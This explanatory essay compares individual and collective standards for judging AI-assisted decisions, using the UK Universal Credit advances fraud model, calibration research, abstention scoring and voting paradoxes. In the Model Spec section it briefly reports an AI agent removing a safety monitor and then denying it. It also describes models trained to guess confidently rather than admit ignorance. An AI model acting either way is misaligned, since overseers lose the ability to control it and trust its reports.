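# Collective and individual epistemic standards for decisions made with AI systems

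## What it means to hold a model, a person or a whole decision system to a standard

An epistemic standard is a rule for judging a belief, a prediction or a conclusion, either by how its holder arrived at it or by how close it comes to the truth. Accuracy is one such standard and having good reasons is another. An individual standard applies to a single person or AI model. A collective standard applies to a group, or to the people, software and rules that together produce a decision. The choice between the two matters in practice because AI models now take part in administrative decisions, which affect a large number of cases. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* that government agencies in the United States decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined.

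### One request for a benefit advance

People in Britain who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions describes how it screens these requests in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record published in December 2025. A machine-learning classifier estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to a caseworker, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The caseworker does not see the score and does not know whether the model picked the case, because the department mixes in a control group of other requests. Claimants can appeal against a refusal by the ordinary route, but there is no separate process for challenging the model.

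Suppose an honest claimant asks for an advance and the model flags the request. The caseworker notices that the address on the claim does not match the tenancy agreement, and declines the request. On appeal, the claimant shows that the landlord mistyped the address, and the department pays. The model was wrong about this request, though it may be right about enough others to be worth using. The caseworker made the wrong decision for a sensible reason. The procedure as a whole reached the right decision, but perhaps after the rent was due.

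The real figures also support different judgements of the model and of the scheme it serves. DWP's *UC Advances Model Fairness Assessment* (2025) reports that the model is around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk, which is respectable for a classifier. But the model may do little for the scheme as a whole. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's most senior official told MPs that caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, for a direct saving of less than £5m. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone, and in the same letter the official credited its wider controls with preventing far more fraud.

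### Accuracy, two kinds of error, and calibration

Accuracy, the share of cases that a judge gets right, doesn't distinguish between false positives and false negatives. In fraud detection, a false positive is an honest request treated as fraudulent, and a false negative is a fraudulent request treated as honest.

In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 requests are fraudulent. The model flags 100 requests, and 12 of those are fraudulent. A random hundred would contain four on average, so the model finds three times as many frauds as random selection would, which is about DWP's ratio. It also misses 28 frauds and flags 88 honest people. A caseworker then reviews the flagged requests and declines ten of the 12 fraudulent ones and, by mistake, four of the 88 honest ones. All four honest claimants appeal, and three win.

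| Who or what is under judgement | Requests | Frauds let through | Honest requests stopped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,000 | 28 of 40 | 88 of 960 | 88.4% |
| Caseworker | 100 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 88 | 94% |
| Whole procedure, after appeals | 1,000 | 30 of 40 | 1 of 960 | 96.9% |

The whole procedure mistakes a smaller share of honest claims for fraud than either the model or the caseworker does, but it lets through a larger share of fraud than either. Review and appeal correct most of the model's false positives but none of its 28 false negatives, because those requests are never reviewed. This result can be predicted from the error rates and the order of the steps, but that order belongs to the procedure as a whole, not to the model or the caseworker. The last column is also a somewhat unreliable guide, because a policy of paying every request unchecked would be right 96%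 of the time.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. If the model gives each of the 100 flagged requests a 12% chance of being fraudulent, and 12 are, it is well calibrated on that group. If it gave each of them a 60% chance instead, it could flag the same requests with the same accuracy, but an official who took the scores at face value would expect 60 frauds. Good calibration does not guarantee that scores are useful. A score of 4% for all 1,000 requests would match the true rate exactly but would not help anyone choose which ones to check.

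A model's accuracy does not show how well calibrated it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, because users can spot that model's likely errors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 language models on 200 questions each and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

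*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case from mathematics, in which a leading model estimated its chances of resolving open research problems. Its average estimate was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), was 0.351, where lower is better. Someone who knew the overall success rate and quoted 0.103 for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The estimates were still informative, because given one problem that the model resolved and one that it did not, it had assigned the higher probability to the resolved one about 71% of the time. Whether miscalibration does damage therefore depends on how people use the estimates. A research group could sensibly use these to decide which problem to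 try first, but would go badly wrong if it used them to plan a budget.

### Result and conduct

Accuracy and calibration are standards of result, which compare what someone concluded, or how confident they were, with what turned out to be true. In *Social Epistemology*, Alvin Goldman (2009) gives the usual ranking, in which believing a truth is best, withholding judgement is second, and believing a falsehood is worst. On this ranking, abstaining (declining to answer or passing a case to someone else) is better than a wrong answer and worse than a right one.

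Standards of conduct instead concern whether there was good reason to believe the conclusion at the time. The classic statement is a story in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician Clifford. A shipowner has doubts about an old emigrant ship, talks himself out of them, lets it sail and collects the insurance when it sinks. He was sincere, but in Clifford's words he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and holds that the owner is just as guilty. Astola and Alfano (2024), in *Social Epistemology*, give a more innocent example of a belief that is right by luck. Someone decides by coin toss whether it is raining and happens to be right, but hardly anyone would call that knowledge.

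The caseworker who declined the honest claimant over a mismatched address passes the test of conduct but fails the test of result. A caseworker who refused a real fraudster out of dislike for his accent would do the reverse. Institutions need both tests. The result of a single case may be luck, but luck mostly averages out over thousands of cases, so a bad record is evidence that something is wrong with the conduct, even when each file looks reasonable.

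A department's conduct can also be held to a standard. The fairness assessment reports that the model flagged requests from some age groups more often than requests from people aged 35 to 44, and that its flags for those groups were correct less often. DWP published this finding and undertook to retrain the model, so it did more to address the problem than Clifford's shipowner did. It also concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination. But too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions for the analysts to test any of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law except age. The department had no measurements for race, disability or the other characteristics. Its conclusion may well be true, but the evidence for it is thin by Clifford's standard.

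### Whether a model has beliefs

Clifford and Goldman wrote about believers, and people disagree about whether a language model believes anything. The argument can proceed without settling this, because we can use what a model "believes" to mean its outputs and stated confidence.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested that reading experimentally. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions or bets. They then checked whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, would predict the others. For the most capable models, this number ranked held-out answers correctly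 in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less consistent. The probabilities that capable models stated in words were fairly good measures of the underlying number.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a stricter account by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, who hold that attributing a belief requires accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, so one verbal report is not enough. Smolin and Wilder's result bears on coherence more than on the other three conditions, and they leave the philosophical question open. Standards of result apply whether or not a model has beliefs, because we can count how many of the requests scored at 12% were fraudulent without settling that question. Standards of conduct are harder to apply to a model, because it can print a plausible reason that had no part in producing its answer. The demand for good reasons then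 falls on the people who build, check and use it.

### Decision systems and how they fail

A decision system is the set of models, people, tools and rules that together produce a decision. Engineers have long used a similar idea, the socio-technical system, which *The Missing Variable* (2025) defines as one that combines technology with human operators, organisational structures, work processes and the external environment. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) define an "AI system" more broadly still, to include procurement, staff incentives and political and economic forces. They include these because disasters often begin there, but a boundary that includes everything makes it hard to say what failed. For the benefit advance, a workable boundary includes whatever could have changed the outcome: the classifier, the score at which it flags a request, the caseworker,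 the rule that hides the score, and the appeal.

What an official answer covers can depend on where the boundary of a decision system is drawn. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, and what proportion officials had upheld. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to a caseworker who decides about payment, so the reply is consistent with the use of that model but gives no figures on it. The following month, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing another model, which selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. AI has a large role in the system if the system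 includes the selection of cases for staff to examine, but no role if it includes only the decisions staff make.

A system-level failure occurs when a whole system produces a bad result that checking each part against its own standard would not reveal. A caseworker who approves files without opening them is not an example, because ordinary supervision should catch that. Kroll and colleagues draw on safety engineering, which has established that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. One of their examples is a model that American health providers used to allocate extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past treatment to represent how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. Testing how well it predicted cost would not have exposed the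 problem, which was that cost was a poor measure of illness. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in use, concludes that measurements of a model do not establish how the system around it performs.

The advances scheme could fail in this way too. A flag counts as correct when a caseworker confirms the fraud, and the department trains the model on past outcomes of this kind. If caseworkers tended to misread the documents of one group of honest claimants and refused them, the model would learn to flag that group, caseworkers would confirm the flags, and the model's measured performance would hold up or even improve. Hiding the score from caseworkers would not help, because the error would already be in the training data. Only a check independent of both the model and the caseworkers could expose the error, and appeals would provide one only if the people wrongly refused used them. There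 is no sign in the published figures that this has happened, but the figures could not rule it out, because they are based on the assumption that the caseworker's verdict is correct.

### From the single knower to the institution

Philosophers took up such questions late. For Descartes, knowledge began with a person's own reasoning, and Locke denied that opinions adopted from other people are knowledge. The Royal Society, founded in 1660, chose a Latin motto that means roughly "take no one's word for it". But Hume and Reid both defended relying on the word of others, and Astola and Alfano point to a much older practice in Islamic scholarship. Scholars accepted a report of the Prophet's sayings only after verifying that every person in the chain of transmission was honest and reliable, so they judged a collective product by checking each person who helped produce it.

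Social epistemology, the study of how people pursue truth with the help of others and through institutions, took shape in the last decades of the twentieth century. Sociologists of science had by then shown how much social life shapes research, and some concluded that talk of truth should be dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* credits Goldman's 1999 book *Knowledge in a Social World* with the most influential reply, which was to keep truth as the standard and ask which social practices reliably lead people to it. Goldman's *Systems-oriented social epistemology* (2010) divides the field into three branches, which study individuals who use evidence from other people, groups that pool their judgements, and whole systems such as courts, science and the press. Meanwhile, Margaret Gilbert and others asked what it means for a group to believe something.

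Goldman writes in the abstract of *Foundations of social epistemics* that social standards are "much the same" as individual ones and only the objects of evaluation differ. Others disagree, and there are now four competing views on how to judge a decision system. The first is that good parts make a good system. Its philosophical form is summativism, which holds that a group's belief is justified, or amounts to knowledge, when enough members justifiably believe or know it. The second is that groups and their members need different standards, because rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones, a claim known as the independence thesis. The third judges a system by its record, in line with process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The fourth is that even an excellent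 record is not enough unless the people inside the system can give reasons for its decisions.

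## The view that good parts make a good system

The simplest way to judge a decision system is to check the models and people in it one by one. On this view, if each of them is accurate, well calibrated and careful, the system will reach sound conclusions, so a bad conclusion means that at least one of them has fallen short. Most testing of AI models relies on some version of this idea, for good practical reasons.

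### Testing, repair and responsibility

A developer can test a model before anyone depends on it, but a developer that supplies thousands of organisations cannot test every combination of model, staff and rules. Five models and 20 offices are 25 things to test separately, but they form 100 pairings, and the number of combinations rises steeply if tools and procedures also vary. The whole system often cannot be fully tested until it is in use, when its mistakes affect real claimants.

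Testing the parts also shows what to repair. When DWP found that its advances model was less accurate for some age groups, it could commit to retraining the model without changing the caseworkers' work. If it had known only that the scheme got 3% of cases wrong, it would not have known what to change. Responsibility is also clearer, because the developer answers for the model and a manager answers for the caseworker, whereas each contributor can blame the others when people judge only the whole.

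In many systems, improving one part improves the whole. In the invented example of 1,000 requests for an advance, the model missed 28 frauds and the caseworker missed two more. If the caseworker had caught those two, 28 frauds would have got through instead of 30, and nothing else would have changed.

### Summativism

Summativism, the philosophical form of this view, treats statements about what a group believes or knows as shorthand for statements about its members. *Three models for collective intellectual virtues* (de Ridder, 2022) cites Anthony Quinton as a source of the idea that a group believes something when most or all of its members do. Strict versions require all members to hold the belief, while looser ones accept a majority or count only the members with the authority to decide. Summativists agree that a group's belief can be justified only if at least one member holds it with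 justification.

The appeal over the mismatched address fits the looser versions of this view well. The official who heard it had good reason to conclude that the claimant was honest, and that justified the department's conclusion, even though the model and the first caseworker had both been wrong.

Defenders like summativism partly because it explains how a department can know something without supposing that the department has a mind of its own. It also matches the ordinary thought that an institution can hardly have reason to believe a conclusion if none of its members did. Goldman's 2014 account of group justification is summative, and one theorem lends some formal support by showing that sufficiently robust individual methods carry over to groups.

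De Ridder applies the same thinking to intellectual virtues such as care and open-mindedness, in what he calls the addition model. Members may share a virtue and reinforce it in each other, or have different virtues that complement one another. But he also describes how the addition can fail. Open-minded people can become credulous together, a creative person and a meticulous one can weaken each other's strengths, and an organisation that puts too much weight on procedure can reject every sound idea from its bold and creative staff. A defender can answer the last case by counting the procedure as a faulty part. The first two are harder to answer, because the trouble comes from combining traits that are good on their own.

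### What OpenAI asks of a model's honesty

AI developers also set standards for individual models. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

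Honesty and transparency form one of the five values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. It should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one because it guesses the user would like it.

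日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026) gives some of the detail in a Japanese comparison of the August and October versions of the Model Spec. The model must distinguish what a user actually said from what it inferred, and must not make unsupported claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. A new principle on human oversight adds that the model's judgement may be wrong even when it is confident, and forbids it to conceal or misrepresent relevant information. The heading "Seek the truth together" is now "Be honest and transparent", which describes a trait of the model rather than something a model and a user do jointly. The change in wording may matter little, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

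OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Its later GPT-5 models clustered in the mid-to-high 80s on its compliance scores. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the Spec was revised, the company had reported that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An honesty norm for individual models explains exactly what was wrong with that denial, and OpenAI can act on that norm without first settling how the rest of the system should work.

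### Tests that reward guessing

The tests that developers use to compare models often work against this norm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with a request for Kalai's birthday and an instruction to answer only if the model knew it. In three attempts, a leading open-weight model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation is a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors, under some simplifying assumptions. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only this initial training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that by giving one point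 for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A birthday picked at random has a one in 365 chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth could give partial credit for "I don't know", but perhaps less than it would give a fair answer that included a made-up claim.

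Training creates similar pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any confident factual account of them must be invented. Models responded much as they do to rare but real concepts. This matters in medicine and law, where rare terms come up often and people consult a model because they lack the expertise to check it.

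### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a different scoring rule. Each question includes a confidence threshold, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above t. A right answer gets one point, "I don't know" gets zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

To see why this works, let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

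p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only when this expression is greater than zero. Multiplying through by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t.

A threshold of 0.5 therefore means a penalty of one point, 0.75 means three, and 0.9 means nine. (The paper prints two for 0.75, but its formula gives three.) For a model that is 80% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points at a threshold of 0.75 and −1 point at 0.9. Some human exams use similar penalties, including India's JEE and, in earlier years, the American SAT.

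Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a wrong answer, but that harm varies with the task and the users, so no test designer can set one penalty that suits everybody. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the threshold stated in the question. A single model can then be the best at every threshold if it answers whenever it is likely enough to be right and abstains otherwise. They call this behavioural calibration, and testers can check it by varying the threshold.

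The rule helps only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. The model that greatly overestimated its chances on open mathematical problems would probably answer far too often. Influential leaderboards would also have to adopt the rule, as Kalai and colleagues accept, because a developer that trains its model to abstain will lose places on any leaderboard that still rewards guessing. So even a sensible standard for individual models depends on what institutions agree to measure.

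### Model A and Model B

Suppose an organisation must choose between two models. Model A answers every case and is right in 92% of them. Model B answers 80% of cases, is right in 98% of those, and passes the rest to a person, who is right in 85% of them.

| Per 1,000 cases | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 920 | 80 | 0 |
| Model B alone | 784 | 16 | 200 |
| Model B with the person | 954 | 46 | 0 |

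If the organisation counts only each model's own right answers, Model A beats Model B by 92% to 78.4%. But Model B with the person is right in 95.4% of cases, so Model B is the better choice, with 46 errors instead of 80. The difference could come from the 200 cases that Model B leaves to the person. If Model A is as good as Model B on the other 800, it gets 784 of them right, which leaves 136 right answers among the 200, or 68%. The person gets 170 of the same 200 right, or 85%.

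A defender of individual standards can reply that this example only discredits a crude standard. A better one can take abstention into account, as the penalty rule does. At a threshold of 0.75, Model A averages 0.68 points per case (0.92 minus three times 0.08) and Model B averages 0.736, so Model B scores higher even though the calculation leaves out the person. The defender can add that the 95.4% came from the accuracy of the two parts and the share of cases each decided.

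This is a good reply, but it depends on the choice of threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, Model A wins by 0.84 to 0.768, and at 0.68 the two models tie. When the model abstains, a person decides the case, so the right threshold depends on how accurate she is. If she is right 85% of the time, the model should answer only when its own chance of being right is above 85%. If she were right only 60% of the time, Model B with her help would score 90.4%, and Model A would be the better choice. This counts all errors as equally bad and ignores the value of her time. If her time is valuable, the threshold should be lower.

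The defender's best answer is that the developer should test a model for behavioural calibration at every threshold, and the organisation that uses it should supply the threshold that suits its staff. This would keep most of the practical advantages of testing models separately, and would clearly improve on tests that reward guessing.

It doesn't supply the person's accuracy on the cases that the model passes to her. Her average accuracy is a poor substitute, because those cases are likely to be harder than most. Someone who is right on 85% of a random sample might be right on only 65% of these, and on fewer if she tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the model. At 65%, Model B with the person would score 91.4%, slightly worse than Model A alone. Her accuracy may also fall if the model sends her 200 cases and she has time to read only 100 properly.

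The organisation can measure her accuracy on these cases only by giving her the cases that this particular model declines. If it later installs a more accurate model, she will receive a different and perhaps harder set of cases, and the old figure will no longer apply. Even if the new model has passed every test of its own and she is as skilled as before, someone will still have to test them together.

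## The view that groups and their members need different standards

According to the independence thesis, rational individuals can form irrational groups, and irrational individuals can form rational ones. If so, even a perfect report on every member would not settle how well the group will perform. The thesis conflicts with the view that sound parts make a system sound, which a defender of individual standards can hold even while accepting that some models and people need testing together. A vote among three people is enough to illustrate how rational individuals can form an irrational group.

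### Three reviewers and an inconsistent majority

Suppose a lender has three reviewers vote on each loan application. Its rules require approval if the applicant's income is sufficient and the documents are genuine, and refusal otherwise.

| | Income sufficient? | Documents genuine? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
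| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly, but their majority votes break it. Most reviewers find that the applicant meets the first condition, and most find that the applicant meets the second, yet most vote to refuse the loan. The result would be the same if the reviewers were three AI models.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. One majority may find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager, who described the problem, admitted to having "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) credit the philosopher Philip Pettit with recognising that the problem extends well beyond courts and naming it the discursive dilemma.

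List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule meeting three modest conditions can guarantee that a group will settle every question, avoid contradiction and accept whatever follows from its own judgments. The conditions are that the rule works for any combination of individually consistent views, treats all members alike and treats all propositions alike. Treating propositions alike means that the group's judgment on each one depends only on what members think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

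The table is enough to prove this for three reviewers. "The income is sufficient", "the documents are genuine" and "the application fails" have two supporters each, so a rule that treats members and propositions alike must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the panel contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the panel must conclude that the application succeeds, since it has to decide one way or the other. But a successful application needs sufficient income and genuine documents, and the panel has rejected both.

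A group can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of its conditions. The lender could let a chair decide, and so stop treating members equally. It could encourage discussion until the reviewers can be placed in a single order where, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end. An odd-numbered panel can then use majority voting without contradicting itself, because the majority will always agree with the person in the middle. Or the lender could require more than two-thirds support for any judgment, which is enough to rule out contradictions when there are three questions. With three reviewers, however, that means unanimity, and this panel would abstain on every question.

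### Voting on the premises or on the verdict

The most common solution is to vote on only some of the questions. If the reviewers vote on income and documents and derive the verdict from those votes, the lender approves a loan that two of its three reviewers would refuse. If they vote only on the verdict, the lender refuses the loan but has trouble explaining why, because most reviewers were satisfied with the income and most with the documents.

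A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Szigeti (2014), in *Why Change the Subject?*, discusses a university committee that must grant tenure if a candidate is excellent in research, teaching and service. Each of the three members thinks the candidate fails on only one criterion, and each picks a different one. All three would refuse tenure, but if they vote on each criterion separately, the candidate passes every vote by two to one and gets tenure.

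Szigeti lists considerations for and against voting on the premises. It keeps a group consistent with its earlier decisions, but it gives power to whoever sets the agenda, and the choice of which questions count as premises may be arbitrary. It also gets closer to the truth in most cases, but not all. To see why, suppose each reviewer is right about each condition 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

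| The application | Panel is right if it votes on the premises | Panel is right if it votes on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| Meets only one | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| Meets neither | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the premises is better at approving good applications, but voting on the verdict is slightly better at refusing bad ones. If the four combinations of good or bad income and documents are equally likely, voting on the premises gives the right verdict about 90% of the time, compared with about 89% for voting on the verdict. A lender that fears bad loans much more than lost customers should still prefer to vote on the verdict.

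A defender of individual standards can again blame a faulty procedure, here the voting rule. But testing the reviewers would not tell the lender which rule to use, because they are equally skilled in both columns of the table. The lender also has to know what kinds of application it receives and what each kind of error costs.

### Learners who share their results

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study groups that keep learning, unlike the panel, which makes only one decision. In each round, every learner chooses one of a fixed set of actions, such as treating a patient with one of several drugs, and gets a result that depends partly on chance. Learners see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A method is a rule that uses this history to assign a probability to each possible next choice.

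Mayo-Wilson and colleagues count a method as successful if the learner's chance of choosing a best action approaches one as the number of rounds grows. They use a long-run standard because limited data cannot be expected to give the exact truth. For example, someone who estimates a coin's bias from the share of heads cannot be exactly right about a fair coin after an odd number of tosses. The standard applies to choices instead of beliefs because a doctor who rotated through all the drugs forever would learn which was best but still prescribe the others.

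They define four criteria. Two apply to a single method, and two apply to a collection of methods, each used by at least one learner.

| Criterion | Who must succeed | In what company |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent in isolation | A learner using the method | None |
| Convergent in an isolated group | Everyone using the collection | Only each other |
| Universally convergent | A learner using the method | Anyone, including people who never learn |
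| Universally convergent as a group | Everyone using the collection | Anyone, provided that the users are connected through one another |

**Theorem 1 shows that a method can succeed alone and fail in a group.** A learner working alone explores in round n with probability 1/n by trying a random action, and otherwise repeats the action that has worked best so far. On average she explores about five times in the first 100 rounds, seven times in the first 1,000 and 14 times in the first million. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never stops exploring for good. Her estimate of every action becomes accurate, and because she also explores less and less often, she ends up choosing a best action almost every time.

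Now suppose she explores less when she can see more results. Her rate in round n is 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of learners whose results she sees, including herself. Alone, she behaves as before. In a group of ten who all see one another's results and use the same method, the rate is 1/n¹⁰. Each learner is certain to explore in round one, but the chance falls below one in a thousand in round two and to about one in 59,000 in round three. The chances across all rounds add up to about 1.001, so each learner explores about once on average. In roughly 99% of cases, none of the ten explores again after the first round.

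Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. In the first round, five learners try A and cure two patients, and the other five try B and cure three. All ten then prescribe B. Its recorded cure rate drifts towards 50%, which is still better than the 40% recorded for A, so unless B has a bad run early on, nobody is likely to try A again. A drug that cures 60% of patients will cure two or fewer out of five about 32% of the time, so A's poor first result is not unusual. A group of two can fail in the same way, because each learner explores only about 1.6 times in total.

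Mayo-Wilson and colleagues point out that exploring less because one has neighbours is equivalent to exploring less as one sees more evidence, which is reasonable, though the rule may seem foolish. Under this rule, every learner is relying on the others to provide variety.

Theorem 2 is that a group can succeed even though every method in it fails alone. The example is a set of learners who each have a favourite action. In round n, such a learner tries her favourite with probability 1/n and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. On her own, she starts with her favourite, because all actions are tied before any results come in. Results are never negative, so an untried action can't overtake her favourite, and she never switches, however poor it is.

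But if every action is somebody's favourite, then someone favours a best action and keeps giving it another chance. She learns how good it is, her neighbours see her results and adopt it, and it spreads from them through the rest of the network. *The Independence Thesis* gives the example of research on how people form concepts, where each psychologist has a favourite theory but will test a rival if the evidence for it becomes compelling. The guarantee depends on every theory having an advocate, so if the only advocate of the best theory retires early, the group is no longer guaranteed to adopt it.

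**Theorem 3 shows that a method that succeeds in some groups may not succeed in all groups.** The example is a reinforcement learner, who gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. If two actions have weights of 3 and 5, she picks the first with probability 3/8. She then adds every payoff she sees, her own or a neighbour's, to the weight of the action that produced it. This method works when she is alone, and also in groups of similar learners if payoffs stay between two positive limits.

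Suppose each payoff is between 1 and 2, and the learner sees her own results and those of two similar learners and seven people who always choose the same inferior action. In each round, those seven people add at least 7 to the weight of the inferior action, while she and the other two learners can add at most 6 to the weights of all other actions combined. In the long run, she chooses the inferior action more than half the time. Her mistake is letting an action gain weight merely because many people take it.

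Theorem 4 favours the individual view. It states that if every member of a group uses a method that works whatever her neighbours do, all of them will succeed. This follows directly, because each member's method works whichever methods her neighbours use. One such method is to explore at rate 1/n, however many neighbours the learner has. She will keep trying every action whatever they do, so the reasoning about the lone learner still applies to her.

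The converse of Theorem 4 is false (Theorem 5). The learners with favourites succeed together in any wider network if they are connected through one another, although none of them would succeed in every network on her own.

Under Theorem 4, a developer can keep to individual standards by requiring each model to work in any group. But this is a far more demanding test than the usual one. The learner that always explores at 1/n and the learner that explores at 1/nᵏ behave identically on their own, so testing each one alone could not tell them apart, yet only one is safe to put in a group. The requirement is also stricter than necessary, because it would exclude all the learners with favourites.

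All five theorems are about the long run, and they don't specify how long that is. They prove that certain methods exist, but not how common those methods are. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues reply to the objection that their model is too simple by saying that any richer model could represent the same methods, so the same divergence would reappear in it. They seem right that the divergence is possible in richer models, but evidence is needed to establish how often it happens in practice.

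### Vices that help and virtues that harm

The learners with favourites are a little dogmatic, and their dogmatism saves the group. *Mandevillian intelligence* (Smart, 2017) gives a general name to such cases, where a shortcoming, limit or bias in individuals helps a group to reach good conclusions. The name refers to Bernard Mandeville, an Anglo-Dutch satirist of the early eighteenth century who argued that private vices such as greed and vanity could make a society prosperous.

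Smart introduces the idea with a finding about individuals. If someone guesses the same quantity several times, the average of the guesses tends to be better than one guess. Hourihan and Benjamin found in 2010 that people with shorter memory spans benefited more from this averaging, plausibly because they remember less of their first guess and so their later guesses depend less on it. For an example from science, Smart cites a study in which Solomon argued that geologists who kept their beliefs against the evidence helped their discipline through a revolution in its theories.

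Smart cautions against assuming that whatever improves the members will improve the group. He does not claim that all vices help, or that groups need them. He defines the term to cover only the successes, so cases where bias harms a group do not count against it. The definition therefore can't help predict which biases will be useful. That requires an account of the mechanism, as in Theorem 2. Smart notes that much of the available research consists of computer simulations.

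A mandevillian vice is a trait that is good in an individual but harmful to a group when too many members have it. Deference to the majority is one example. Someone with no special knowledge will usually do well to adopt the majority view, because many independent opinions taken together tend to be more accurate than one. But if everyone does this, the majority view no longer reflects independent opinions. Open-mindedness can cause a similar problem. A court needs an open-minded judge, but a defence lawyer who kept seeing the force of the prosecution's case would serve it badly.

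These examples suggest that many groups need a mixture of dispositions more than any single one. Someone then has to decide who takes which role, and the assignment can be unfair. For example, a group that benefits from having both forgiving and vindictive members may well expect the women to be the forgiving ones.

### Why stubborn guessers may not be irrational

In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) argue that the two halves of the independence thesis do not deserve equal trust as explanations of real events. They accept the theorems, and they find it unsurprising that rational individuals often do badly as a group, since there is no general reason why separate choices should add up to a common good. But they see two reasons to doubt explanations that attribute a real group's success to its members' irrationality. Apparently irrational behaviour often turns out to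 make sense when researchers look at it more closely, and it would be quite a coincidence if people's errors regularly benefited everyone else.

The test case for this view is the information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and so conceal what they know. The standard experiment uses two urns. In one, two-thirds of the balls are white, and in the other, two-thirds are black. The experimenter picks an urn at random, and participants take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. If the first two people say "white", a third who draws a black ball should still say "white", because the evidence is two to one for the white urn. From then on everybody should say "white" whatever they draw, so the announcements carry no new information. If the first two draws were misleading, the whole group will be wrong.

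People follow the crowd less than this reasoning recommends. Rich and Liu report an experiment by Anderson and Holt in which 26% of guesses followed the participant's own draw when it conflicted with the total evidence. In another study, market professionals who could either start a cascade or trust their own draw did the latter 51% of the time, compared with 39% for students. The professionals earned about as much as the students and fell into fewer mistaken cascades. On the usual account, the people who trusted their own draws were irrational, but their groups benefited.

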